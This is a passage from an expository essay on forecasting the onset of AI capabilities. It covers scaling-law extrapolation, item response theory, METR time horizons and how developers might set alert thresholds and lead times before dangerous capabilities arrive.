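where c and a are constants for the task. The formula comes from the scaling law for text prediction, and it means that −ln P shrinks by the same factor each time size is multiplied by a given amount. Suppose −ln P halves with every fourfold increase in size, starting from a pass rate of 1 in 100,000.

| Relative size | −ln P | Pass rate | Expected passes in 200 |
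|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.5 | 0.001% | 0 |
| 4 | 5.8 | 0.3% | 1 |
| 16 | 2.9 | 6% | 11 |
| 64 | 1.4 | 24% | 47 |
| 256 | 0.7 | 49% | 97 |

An ordinary test would show almost nothing for the first two models and then a steep climb, while PassUntil would show a steady trend from the beginning.

Hu and colleagues trained models with 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters and used them to predict the results of one with 2.4 billion. On HumanEval, the programming test, they predicted a pass rate of 5.987%, and the actual rate was 5.990%. With a second set of models trained on different data, they predicted 4.40%, and the actual rate was 4.28%. On a task that asks a model to name a film from emojis, they predicted 0.31%, which was 19% above the actual 0.26%.

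The predictions were for a model only 1.6 times as large as the biggest one used to make them, which corresponds to about 2.6 times the training compute. The target model's highest pass rate was 6%, so the predictions covered only a slight improvement at low pass rates, well short of dependable use. They also excluded multiple-choice tests, where lucky guesses would far outnumber the rare real successes.

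The method also worked poorly on eight tasks that test whether models can follow unusual patterns in their prompts. On five of them, performance increasingly outpaced the formula as models grew, so a forecast from the small models would have been too low. On the other three, the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 tries, which left gaps in the data. Hu and colleagues proved that multiple steps could not explain the acceleration if each step followed their formula, because the hardest step would increasingly limit the whole task and slow progress. They suggested that a better internal mechanism takes over as models grow, but tested this only by fitting a curve to results they already had.

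*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) extended this kind of forecast by predicting the pass rate of the model with the most compute from models with less. It found the forecasts useful if the largest of these had at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. The error in −ln P, where P is the pass rate, was then about 10%. For a true pass rate of 5%, that means a forecast between about 3.7% and 6.7%. Forecasting whether a model would succeed at least once in 10,000 tries required a model with about a thirtieth of the target's compute, and the relative errors were larger.

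### Predicting from other benchmarks

Results on other tests can help predict a task's scores when its own scores so far are near the floor. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, trained a small neural network on 56,143 BIG-Bench results. It explained 95% of the variation in randomly held-back results for ordinary tasks, and 94% for tasks on Wei and colleagues' list of emergent abilities. But the training data often contained other models' results for the same task, so the network could learn that a jump had already occurred elsewhere. When the researchers held back all the results for certain combinations of model families and tasks, the share of variation explained across all tasks fell to 86%. The network also predicted some jumps that did not occur.

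In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) reduced the standard benchmark scores of 77 public models from 21 families to three numbers per model, which accounted for about 97% of the variation in scores. They then fitted an S-curve to predict a model's score on a new task from those three numbers. They note that this method is related to item response theory.

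They tested the method on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, including unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. For those two, they fitted the curve to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, and predicted the scores of 30 models trained with more. The curve often correctly predicted where scores would rise, even when the models used to fit it scored only slightly above chance. Predictions from training compute alone were much worse, probably because model families differ in how efficiently they use compute.

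Ruan and colleagues also published their formulas in May 2024 and tested them that September on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The predictions held up, which is stronger evidence than a test on old models because nobody could have adjusted the formulas to fit the new results. On the arithmetic tasks, however, many of the models within the usual compute limit for fitting were already nearly perfect, so Ruan and colleagues lowered that limit to a quarter of its usual value and removed a mathematics benchmark from the predictors.

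The method cannot give a date by itself. It predicts a new model's score on a harder task from its scores on standard benchmarks, so someone still has to forecast when a model with those benchmark scores will exist. The method also depends on the harder task requiring the same abilities as the benchmarks.

### Bringing onset forward by finetuning

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, worked with models that ordinary prompting left at or close to chance. Finetuning means training an existing model further on examples of a task. They found that it makes a capability appear in weaker models, and that more examples bring the onset further forward. Their forecast has three steps:

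1. Take saved copies of a model from different points in its training, all before onset, and finetune each on different numbers of examples.
2. For each number of examples, find the loss at which the score leaves the floor.
3. Fit a curve to those points, and extend it back to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt.

The curve has the form

loss at onset = k × (ln D)^a + C

where D is the number of examples and k, a and C are constants. They used loss instead of size because models with the same loss had similar scores, whatever their size.

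Snell and colleagues fitted the curve to a 3-billion-parameter model and checked it on models of 7 and 13 billion. On all four benchmarks, the forecast fell within 0.1 units of the loss at which onset occurred. They then removed the later copies of the smaller model to see how early they could have made the forecast. On MMLU, they could predict onset using models trained with 4.3 times less compute than the first model past onset. The factor was 3.9 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 2.3 on a test of grammar, and 1.9 on a test of common sense. Earlier forecasts failed, and on GSM8K one forecast failed between two that succeeded.

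If developers increased training compute fourfold each year, the best of these results would give about a year's notice. Snell and colleagues point out that OpenAI had predicted capabilities of GPT-4 from models with a thousandth of its compute, but those were capabilities already past onset. The comparison is rough because the tasks and methods differ, but the gap between a factor of four and a factor of a thousand suggests that forecasting is much easier once scores have started to rise.

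They also tried a harder case, the programming test APPS. The largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16% of its problems. Using finetuning, they forecast onset at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this because Meta had released no Llama 2 model that large. They warn that finetuning on one task may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills.

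### Rare behaviours in a model that already exists

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) covers a different kind of onset, where the model stays the same but far more people use it. A harmful answer may not appear in a test of a thousand questions but still appear after release, when users ask millions. The method estimates the probability of the harmful output for each test question and extrapolates from the highest estimates.

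Suppose, as a simplified example, that one question in 10 gives the harmful output a probability of at least one in a million, and one in 100 gives it at least one in 10,000. Between the two, −ln P falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by a third again with each further tenfold increase in the number of questions, one question in 1,000 will reach 0.2% and one in 100,000 will reach 6.5%. The tester can predict the 6.5% figure without having found such a question.

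In the experiments, the forecasts correctly predicted how often questions would exceed a given probability even though no test question had exceeded it. The shape of the curve mattered greatly. A log-normal curve, a common choice for skewed data, moderately underestimated the most extreme probabilities and, as a result, severely underestimated how often bad questions would occur. The method applies directly to onset defined as one success in many tries, but it does not predict when a later model will do something that the present one cannot.

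### When a finer score predicts a useful one

Edit distance and the probability of the correct answer can be measured only if someone has written down the correct answer. Repeated sampling needs only a reliable way to check answers, such as running a program to see whether it works. A forecaster who wants to know when models will discover a new kind of cyberattack has no answer to compare against, but may be able to test whether an attack succeeds.

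Repeated sampling also needs some successes, and these can be expensive to find. At the Remote Labor Index's original limit of $30 per project, 100,000 attempts at a single project could cost $3 million, not including the cost of judging the results. Finetuning avoids this expense but requires examples of the task done well, which may not exist for a new capability and may be dangerous to collect.

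The hardest requirement to meet is a reason to believe that the smooth quantity predicts the useful one. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed existing data on predicting task performance from the loss of smaller models. After the usual mathematical transformation, the results fitted a straight line closely in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could completely change the trend.

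Two models can have nearly the same loss but different capabilities. Berti and colleagues report an experiment by Elhady and colleagues (2025), who further trained two copies of a Llama 2 model to adapt it to languages such as Basque. The training data for one copy also included some English text. Both copies became almost equally good at predicting text in the new language, but their scores on multiple-choice tests differed by up to seven points. The copy trained without English had lost most of its ability to learn from examples in a prompt.

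Results are more favourable to forecasting when the models were trained in similar ways. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that loss corresponds to capability across models of different sizes and designs as long as the training data stay the same. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) found that accuracy on several popular benchmarks followed a simple power law in training compute when the ratio of training text to parameters was fixed. A developer can use such regularities to plan a larger version of its own model, but an outsider forecasting several companies' future models cannot assume that their data and methods will stay the same.

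*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fixed formula with a neural network trained on the past scores and losses of many public models. The network predicted accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-curves. This clearly improves score forecasts in general, but an average can hide a badly missed onset. The average error would be the same if 65 of the forecasts were off by one point each and the remaining one was off by 66.

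## Why the difficulty of an unsolved task is unknown

When every model fails a task, calibration gives only a lower limit on the task's difficulty. To estimate how difficult it is, a forecaster needs an assumption or evidence other than test results.

### What a string of failures shows

Suppose ten models try an item once each and all fail. The best has an ability of 0, the next −0.5, and so on down to −4.5. If the item's discrimination is 1 and nobody can guess the answer, the chance that all ten fail is 14% for a difficulty of 0, 96% for a difficulty of 4 and 99.99% for a difficulty of 10. As with a score of zero on a whole test, the failures are little help in telling a difficulty of 4 from one of 10. Yet if the best model's ability rises by one logit a year, a model will pass half the time after four years in the first case and ten in the second. Testing another hundred weak models would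 not help, because they would fail in either case.

Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that benchmark data may give only an order, not distances. This objection clearly holds for an item that every model fails. The results show that the item is probably harder than those some models pass, but not how much harder.

A statistical program can still output a number if it starts from a prior, which is an assumption, made before any results come in, about how difficulties are distributed. The next table shows the average difficulty it would estimate after the ten failures, using normal priors centred on 0 with three different spreads.

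| Assumed spread of difficulties | Estimated difficulty | Wait for a 50% pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 logit | 0.9 | 11 months |
| 2 logits | 2.0 | 2 years |
| 4 logits | 3.9 | 3 years 10 months |

All three rows use the same ten failures, so the forecast quadruples because the assumption changed. A researcher who instead sets a maximum difficulty will get an estimate at or near that maximum, which is just as arbitrary.

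A single pass would set the missing upper limit on the item's difficulty. If the best model passed the item on its next try, a difficulty of 10 would be very hard to believe, because at that difficulty the model would have a 1 in 22,000 chance of passing. The estimate therefore becomes informative at about the time of the event the forecaster wanted to predict.

In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) estimated the difficulty of tasks from several benchmarks, including the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench. They left out the Cybench tasks that no model had solved because they considered the difficulty estimates for those tasks unreliable. That was reasonable for their purpose, but those are the tasks for which the onset of capability was still to come.

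### Why new benchmarks look harder than they are

The same problem affects whole benchmarks when most scores are low. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because most of their results came from the "flat part of the sigmoid", the nearly level start of the score curve.

Difficulty and slope are hard to separate on that part of the curve. A score of 2% corresponds to −3.9 logits. If the benchmark's slope is 4, its midpoint is about one unit of capability above the model, but if the slope is 1, the midpoint is 3.9 units above. At the same source's estimated pace of 0.55 units a year, models would reach the first midpoint in less than two years and the second in about seven. A second model's score would help to fix the slope, but only if it differed from the first by more than chance variation.

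Selection can also make a benchmark look harder than it is. Filters like the one used for *Humanity's Last Exam* keep some questions that models failed by bad luck. If each of five models has a 10% chance of passing a question, all five will fail it 59% of the time. The question is only 2.2 logits beyond those models, but calibration on those five failures alone would put no upper limit on its difficulty. Fresh attempts by the same models would give a fairer estimate, because those attempts played no part in selecting the question.

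### Predicting hard questions from easy ones

Truong and colleagues tested whether ability measured on easy questions predicts results on hard ones. They used 6,612 saved copies of small language models and 37,682 multiple-choice questions from ten benchmarks. The models came in 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and had been trained on 25 mixtures of text.

They split each benchmark into an easy half and a hard half, based on the average probability that all the copies gave to the correct option. They then estimated each copy's ability from the easy questions alone and combined it with the known difficulties of the hard questions to predict its score on the hard half. The predicted scores followed the actual ones closely as training compute increased. Ability measured on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, also predicted results on its harder companion, ARC Challenge.

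A smaller experiment gave similar results for repeated sampling, where a model tries each question many times. It used 12 language models and 120 questions, with up to 2,500 tries per question. Ability measured on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, predicted how success on the 2025 AIME would rise with the number of tries.

These results support the idea that models have an ability that carries over from easy questions to hard ones of the same kind. They don't show how to forecast performance on an unsolved question, because Truong and colleagues already knew how difficult the hard questions were. They had calibrated those difficulties on the answers of models trained on five of the 25 text mixtures, and those models covered the same sizes as the ones whose scores the researchers predicted. In the sampling experiment, they removed questions with extremely low pass rates. They acknowledge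 that the method needs difficulties calibrated on earlier models' answers, and that those difficulties may not hold if the testing conditions change.

### How many models calibration needs

Even when some models pass an item, the estimate of its difficulty is imprecise if few models have taken the test. That estimate comes from the item's own results, so adding other items to the benchmark improves the estimates of the models' abilities but does little to improve the estimate of any one item's difficulty.

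Suppose 26 models try an item once each, and the forecaster knows their abilities exactly. If each has an even chance of passing, the standard error of the item's difficulty is 1 / sqrt(26 × 0.25), or 0.39 logits. If each has a 2% chance, the standard error is about 1.4 logits. If ability rises by one logit a year, that is an uncertainty of about 1.4 years in either direction, before allowing for any error in the rate.

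Truong and colleagues used a simulation with 100 questions to test how many models are needed to recover the questions' true difficulties. With the simplest item response formula, they needed at least 64 models to do this accurately from pass-or-fail results. Their preferred method, which uses the probability of a correct answer instead of a single pass or fail, was nearly perfect with two models. When the formula also included discrimination, pass-or-fail results approached the accuracy of the preferred method only at 128 models.

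Truong and colleagues drew the simulation's abilities and difficulties from the same normal distribution, so few questions were far out of reach of every model. This favoured their method, because such questions matter for onset and are the hardest to calibrate. They also added random errors of about one percentage point to the probabilities. An error that size makes little difference to a question that models pass 30% of the time, but it hides the difference between a pass rate of one in a thousand and one in a million. To calibrate a question that difficult, researchers would have to measure very small probabilities, for example by running the model many thousands of times.

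Real models also provide less evidence than the same number of simulated ones, because language models resemble one another and tend to make the same mistakes. Similarly, ten failures by one model are weaker evidence than ten failures by unrelated models, because a model that fails a task once usually fails it again for the same reason. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) examined sets of repeated runs on software tasks and found that 83% were unanimous, with every run passing or every run failing. A standard statistical model that treats the runs as independent predicts about 60%.

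### Human time as a substitute for difficulty

People can do many tasks that no AI model can, and the time they take is a possible measure of difficulty. METR's time-horizon method uses it in place of a difficulty calibrated on models. Nguyen and Fithian describe the procedure for METR's set of 228 software tasks:

1. Software engineers attempt each task, typically about four times in all. The task's human time is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts.
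2. For 29% of the tasks, METR could not obtain a valid time, for instance because too few people succeeded. An expert's value takes its place.
3. AI models attempt the same tasks, several times each, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.
4. A statistical program fits a curve that relates each model's chance of passing to the logarithm of human time.

The fitted curve can be written as

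ln(P / (1 − P)) = discrimination × (log2(time horizon) − log2(human time))

METR's formula for the chance that an AI model passes a task is the item response formula, with the logarithm of the model's time horizon as ability and the logarithm of the time a human needs as difficulty. METR originally fitted a separate discrimination for each model. Suppose a model has a time horizon of one hour and a discrimination of 0.85 per doubling of task length. A four-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the log-odds of passing are −1.7 and the model passes about 15% of the time.

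The formula gives a difficulty for an unsolved task once a person has done it. If the best time horizon is 27 hours, a task that takes a person 216 hours is three doublings away. At METR's recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, in about 11 months models should pass such tasks half the time. This estimate doesn't require a model to have solved anything similar, but it assumes that human time and difficulty are related in the same way for longer tasks.

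Liu and colleagues tested that relationship on 170 of METR's tasks. They estimated each task's difficulty from which models passed it and which failed, without using the human times. Difficulty rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, which explained 81% of the variation in difficulty. Each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to a task that took people 2.26 times as long.

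They used the line in reverse to predict human times for other benchmarks from model results. On Cybench, 92.3% of the predictions were between half and twice the time the fastest human team took. If predictions for unsolved tasks were as accurate, most would shift a forecast by at most one doubling, or 3.6 months at the recent pace. But this check covered only tasks that a model had solved, and the line explained less than half of the variation in the Cybench times (R² = 0.45).

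Liu and colleagues also found similar progress with this method. Time horizons doubled about every six months, and the best models of 2025 passed half of the tasks that would take a person roughly one and a half to two and a half hours. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimated a doubling time of four to five months by relating its own capability estimates to the logarithm of METR's time horizons, with an R² of 0.85. Neither estimate is independent of METR's, because both studies used METR's results to convert their scales into human time.

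### Where the link is flat

Nguyen and Fithian fitted a flexible curve to the 228 tasks, using results from 26 AI models. Difficulty was nearly the same for tasks that took people between 2 and 30 minutes, and rose almost in a straight line elsewhere. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), the set includes 155 of the 170 tasks that Liu and colleagues used earlier. The two studies are compatible because the tasks range from seconds to many hours, so a straight line can still have a high R² despite a flat stretch in the middle.

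For models of the GPT-4 period, the flat stretch makes progress look faster than it was. A model whose time horizon rises from 3 to 30 minutes has improved much less than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold. The flat stretch also means that models become able to do 5-minute and 25-minute tasks at nearly the same time, whereas a straight line would separate them by more than two doublings of the time horizon.

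Nguyen and Fithian checked the curve by predicting results for groups of tasks left out of the fit. Both versions of their curve were more accurate than the straight line on all 12 measures. Most of the gain came from AI models with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for the strongest models the curves nearly coincided. So the correction changes past time horizons more than current ones.

After rescaling, their estimates of ability were almost identical to METR's published time horizons (R² of 0.996). METR's chart may therefore be a good record of how fast ability has risen, even where it is a poor guide to which tasks a model can do. Predicting when a model will solve an unsolved task requires both the trend in ability and the task's difficulty, which the forecaster has to estimate from how long the task takes humans.

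### Tasks longer than the test

Nguyen and Fithian point out that nothing in principle requires the line to continue past the longest tasks in METR's set, which take people up to 30 hours. The next stretch could be flat or unusually steep. The forecast for the 216-hour task in the example was 11 months. If difficulty rose twice as fast with each doubling beyond 27 hours, the wait would be 22 months. If difficulty did not rise at all, models would pass 216-hour tasks as soon as they passed 27-hour ones.

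*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a reason to expect flattening. Cotra, who works at METR, observes that a one-hour task such as fixing a failing test is nearly impossible to divide among several people, while a month-long project is fairly easy to split up. Much long work may consist of shorter tasks. If so, AI agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size, with some agents dividing up the work and others doing the pieces.

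Cotra thinks dividing a long project into pieces probably won't work completely, because people working on it benefit from understanding the whole. Dividing a six-month project into pieces that don't require this understanding might itself be a two-month task. As the earlier calculation for ten-step tasks showed, a project with more steps also gives an agent more chances to fail, unless the agent can find and correct its mistakes. Existing data are not enough to tell whether this effect outweighs the benefit of dividing the work in projects that last months.

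Human times are least certain for the longest tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) counted 31 tasks in METR's set with a human time of eight hours or more, and only five of those times were measured. The rest were estimates, which are judgements about how hard the task looks. These long tasks are also the ones for which a forecaster most needs to know how human time relates to difficulty.

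Having few long tasks also makes the estimates of time horizons less precise. In February 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That range covers 3.6 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the recent pace. Cotra had forecast in January that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. After the Opus 4.6 result, Cotra raised the forecast to more than 100 hours but doubted that METR would be able to measure it.

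In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. This is much closer to Cotra's first forecast than to the second, though it comes from different tasks and the year was not yet over.

### How sturdy the trend is

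METR's original analysis treats each human time as exactly known. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results without that assumption:

- The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.
- Including the uncertainty in human times widened the margins around the time horizons by 14%.
- Taking account of people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, raised the time horizons by 28% to 47%.
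- A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would raise or lower the time horizons by a factor of 2.3.

The trend is more reliable than the individual values because an error that multiplies every human time by the same factor moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. Such an error doesn't affect a forecast either if the people who time a new task work at the same speed as those who timed the old ones. The task's length and the time horizon are then wrong by the same factor, so the ratio between them is still correct. But a forecaster who mixes sources, by comparing METR's time horizons with an employer's record of how long a project took, could be wrong by a factor of 2.3. That is 1.2 doublings, which would shift the forecast date by a little over four months.

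According to ErnestScribbler, time horizons could have grown faster than METR's chart shows if more skilled people attempted the harder tasks. The recorded times for those tasks would then be too short compared with the times for easy ones. Testing this requires data about the individual engineers, which ErnestScribbler has asked METR to provide.

A well-measured trend can also be consistent with different forecasts. Earlier in 2026, Jonas Moss reanalysed METR's data with Bayesian methods, in a post that Nguyen and Fithian cite, and found that four shapes of growth fitted the past equally well but gave different forecasts. The table uses a simple calculation to show how quickly such differences grow. It starts from a time horizon of 27 hours and a first doubling that takes 3.6 months, and gives the months needed to reach longer time horizons.

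| Length of each later doubling | 54 hours | 108 hours | 1,728 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% shorter than the one before | 3.6 | 6.8 | 17 |
| The same | 3.6 | 7.2 | 22 |
| 10% longer than the one before | 3.6 | 7.6 | 28 |

The three forecasts for 108 hours differ by less than a month. For 1,728 hours, about ten months of full-time work, they differ by 11 months. Results on existing tasks vary by more than the early differences between the rows, so a forecaster would have to wait for several more doublings to learn which row is right.

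The shape of a single model's curve also matters, especially if onset means the first rare successes. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared METR's curve with one in which the chance of success decays exponentially with human time. On Project Euler, a collection of mathematical programming problems, both curves ranked the models similarly and gave similar time horizons.

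METR's curve and the exponential curve can still disagree greatly about long tasks. Both would fit a model that passes one-hour tasks half the time and 19-minute tasks 80% of the time, but for ten-hour tasks METR's curve gives a pass rate of 5.6% and the exponential curve gives 0.1%. A user who can try a ten-hour task 100 times and check the answers would probably succeed under the first curve and probably fail under the second, at least if the tries were independent. Their agreement about the 50% mark doesn't show which curve is right at low pass rates.

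### Outside software

The time a task takes a person predicts its difficulty for AI well on METR's software tasks, but less consistently elsewhere. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests agents on 108 computer-use tasks. Two annotators estimated how long each would take a person. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fully completed 24% of the tasks estimated at under 45 minutes, 19% and 17% of those in the next two groups by length, 5% of those estimated at 137 to 163 minutes, and none in the longest group.

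METR's method assumes this pattern, but the groups are small. The 24% is six tasks out of 25, and the zero is based on 17 failures, which are compatible with a true pass rate of up to 16%. The results support the idea that pass rates fall as tasks get longer, but they don't establish how steeply. The longest tasks again give only a lower limit on difficulty.

The time a task takes humans is a worse guide to its difficulty for models in other fields. The Center for AI Safety found that longer projects on the Remote Labor Index were no harder for models than shorter ones. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own finding that human time was only weakly related to success on tests of understanding video, and a study by Mertens and colleagues that found a weak relationship across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. A forecaster therefore can't assume that a rule learned on software will predict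 the difficulty of an unsolved task in another kind of work. The forecaster has to check the rule against tasks of that kind that some models pass and others fail, and for a new capability there may be few or none.

Nguyen and Fithian note that a single scale of difficulty can be useful even if difficulty is only weakly related to how long tasks take humans. Tasks can still differ consistently in how hard they are for models, and some other property may predict this better. They suggest that human time may not be the best measure for robots. But researchers would first have to calibrate any new measure on solved tasks, so they still wouldn't know whether it holds for unsolved ones.

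### What a single ability scale misses

All these methods give each AI model one number, which can leave out a lot. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested how well scores on single benchmarks predict METR's time horizons, and the median R² across 18 benchmarks was 0.62. For SWE-bench Verified and LiveBench, the predictions were worse than using the average time horizon for every model. Few models had both a benchmark score and a time horizon, so the figures for individual benchmarks are rough, but the combined scale predicted time horizons better than most of the benchmarks in it did.

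In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's daily work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, including the two models that ranked highest on its general capability index. A forecaster who knew only the index could not have known what score a model would need to meet that standard.

METR's November update also included tasks that call for judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), summarising coverage in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff considered none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They had improved at designing tests, where METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and models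 from a year earlier "clearly below" it. These ratings are too coarse for anyone to calculate a pace in logits yet, so the general trend does not help predict when the next step will come.

A second ability can delay onset by years. Suppose a model must succeed at both parts of a task to complete it. The first part depends on general ability, which is 2 logits below the required level and rises by one logit a year. The second depends on a separate skill, which is also 2 logits short but rises by only a quarter of a logit a year. A forecaster who looked only at general ability would predict a 50% pass rate in two years. By then the model would succeed at the first part half the time and at the second 18% of the time, and complete 9% of the tasks. It would take about eight years to reach 50%.

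Statisticians can add more dimensions, as Ruan and colleagues did with their three numbers per model. Extra dimensions improve the fit to past results, but estimating each one requires enough items and enough varied models. Adding dimensions can't measure a skill that no existing test item depends on. If a few items do depend on the skill but every model fails them, those failures look the same as failures on items that are simply very hard.

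A new capability is more likely than an average task to depend on something the general scale misses. As general ability rises, models solve the tasks that depend mainly on it, so a growing share of the unsolved tasks are hard for some other reason. The ten failures at the start of this section give an estimate of the size of this effect. Suppose, as in the first row of the table of priors, that an item's difficulty predicted from human time is 0, so the best model should pass it half the time, and that such predictions are typically wrong by one logit. After ten failures, the best estimate of the difficulty rises to 0.9, and the expected onset is 11 months later than predicted from human time alone.

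The correction is negligible for tasks far beyond current models. If the difficulty estimated from human time is 4, all ten models were expected to fail, so their failures raise the estimate by less than 0.1. The forecaster can then rely only on human time, and will not learn that the task depends on a missing skill until models that were expected to succeed keep failing.

The missing skill can also arrive early. When developers begin to train models on a neglected kind of task, performance on it may improve much faster than general ability, as happened in mathematics and programming. If developers find a way to train on tasks whose answers are harder to check, a capability that has lagged behind the general trend for years could catch up within a few model releases, and no one could have predicted the date from earlier scores.

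## How to place a warning threshold when the date of onset is uncertain

A developer that waits for the first success on a dangerous task gets no warning, because the capability has already arrived. Until then, scores on the task are near zero and its difficulty is unknown. The developer can instead track an easier, related test while its scores are mid-range and show how fast models are improving, and act when models reach a set score, called the alert threshold. The capability threshold is the level of dangerous capability at which the developer has said stronger safeguards are needed. The lead time is the time between models reaching the alert threshold and reaching the capability threshold.

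*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes a similar practice. Developers choose a safety buffer, measured in months or in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms), and a test result that indicates a model is that far from the threshold. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) likewise recommends testing at the critical level and within a margin of it. Developers can use item response theory to calculate how large the margin should be.

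### From a gap in ability to a lead time

If the best model's ability rises at a steady rate,

lead time = (ability at the capability threshold − ability at the alert threshold) / growth in ability per year

Suppose models pass half the items on the easier test at an ability of 0 logits, and the developer sets the alert there. It defines the capability threshold as the ability at which models pass the dangerous task half the time, and estimates this at 4 logits, plus or minus 1.5. Ability is growing by 2 logits a year but could grow by 4. The central estimate of the lead time is 4 / 2, or 2 years. In the worst case, the threshold is at 2.5 logits and ability grows by 4 logits a year, so the lead time is 2.5 / 4 years, or 7.5 months.

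Growth rates of 2 and 4 logits a year are both plausible. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula that connects a model's 50% and 80% time horizons. An 80% pass rate is 1.4 logits above a 50% pass rate, so if a model's 80% time horizon is a fifth of its 50% time horizon, a fivefold difference in task length corresponds to 1.4 logits. The tenfold yearly growth that *METR Time Horizons* reports is then 2 logits a year, and the roughly threefold yearly growth before 2024 is about 1. The pace has therefore doubled once, and a second doubling would bring it to 4.

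Now suppose safeguards take 9 months to build and the developer tests its models every 6 months. A model could pass the alert threshold just after a test, so the developer has to allow for the full interval, which makes 15 months in all. The alert must then be no higher than

lowest plausible capability threshold − fastest plausible growth × (time to build safeguards + time between tests)

This is 2.5 − 4 × 1.25, or −2.5. At that ability, models score only about 8% on the easier test.

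The next table shows how far the developer could raise the alert threshold by improving one part of the plan. The last column gives the lead time if the central estimates are right.

| Change to the example | Alert at ability | Score on the easier test | Central lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2.5 | 8% | 39 months |
| Difficulty of the dangerous task known to within 0.5 | −1.5 | 18% | 33 months |
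| Tests every month | −0.8 | 30% | 29 months |
| Safeguards take 3 months | −0.5 | 38% | 27 months |
| Growth certain not to exceed 2 logits a year | 0 | 50% | 24 months |
| Tests every month and safeguards take 3 months | 1.2 | 76% | 17 months |

Developers can do little to make the pace of progress more certain, but they can test more often and build part of the safeguards in advance. Doing both lets them set the warning threshold higher than perfect knowledge of the pace would.

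The dangerous task could also be easier than the worst case of 2.5. If the 1.5 is a standard error, the chance of that is one in six. Using a lower worst case, with a one in twenty chance that the task is easier still, would move the alert down to about −3.5, where the score is 3%.

These figures assume that the danger begins at a 50% pass rate. If an attacker can check each result and try 100 times, the danger could begin up to 5 logits lower. For a difficulty of 4, it could therefore begin at an ability of about −1, before models pass half of the easier test. The developer has to decide which pass rate is dangerous before it can calculate a lead time.

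### A ladder of overlapping tests

Setting the alert at a score of 8% brings back the problem the easier test was meant to solve, which is that low scores measure ability imprecisely. On 200 written-answer items, the standard error of ability is 0.27 logits at that score, compared with 0.14 at a score of 50%. On four-option items, guessing raises it to 0.62 logits, or nearly four months of progress at 2 logits a year. The pace of progress before the alert is even harder to measure. If ability is growing by 4 logits a year, the expected score six months before the alert is 1%, or about two items out of 200.

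The remedy is to add tests even easier than the first one, and harder ones as models improve. Each test is most useful while scores on it are between about 10% and 90%. If its items are equally difficult and have a discrimination of 1, that range extends 2.2 logits on either side of the test's midpoint. Spacing the midpoints no more than 2.2 logits apart keeps at least two tests in their useful range at every ability between the lowest midpoint and the highest.

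Because the tests overlap, evaluators can use models with mid-range scores on two neighbouring tests to measure the difference in difficulty rather than assume it. The overlap also reveals when a test is faulty or has leaked into training data, because its results will disagree with its neighbour's. The spacing suits the testing schedule too. At 4 logits a year, ability rises by 2 logits between six-monthly testing rounds, so each test gives at least two useful readings before it saturates.

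Suppose a developer is limited to 200 items. It can put them all in one test with a midpoint of 0, or divide them equally among four tests with midpoints of −4, −2, 0 and 2. The table compares the standard errors of the ability estimates.

| Ability | One test of 200 items | Four tests of 50 items |
|---|---|---|
| −4.5 | 0.68 logits | 0.25 logits |
| −2.5 | 0.27 logits | 0.21 logits |
| 0 | 0.14 logits | 0.20 logits |
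| 2.5 | 0.27 logits | 0.25 logits |

The ladder of four tests is less precise than the single test near the middle of that test's range, but much more precise below the alert, where the developer needs to measure the pace of progress. Models with an ability of −2.5 score 82%, 38%, 8% and 1% on the four tests, so the developer can base the alert mainly on the 38% score instead of the 8% score.

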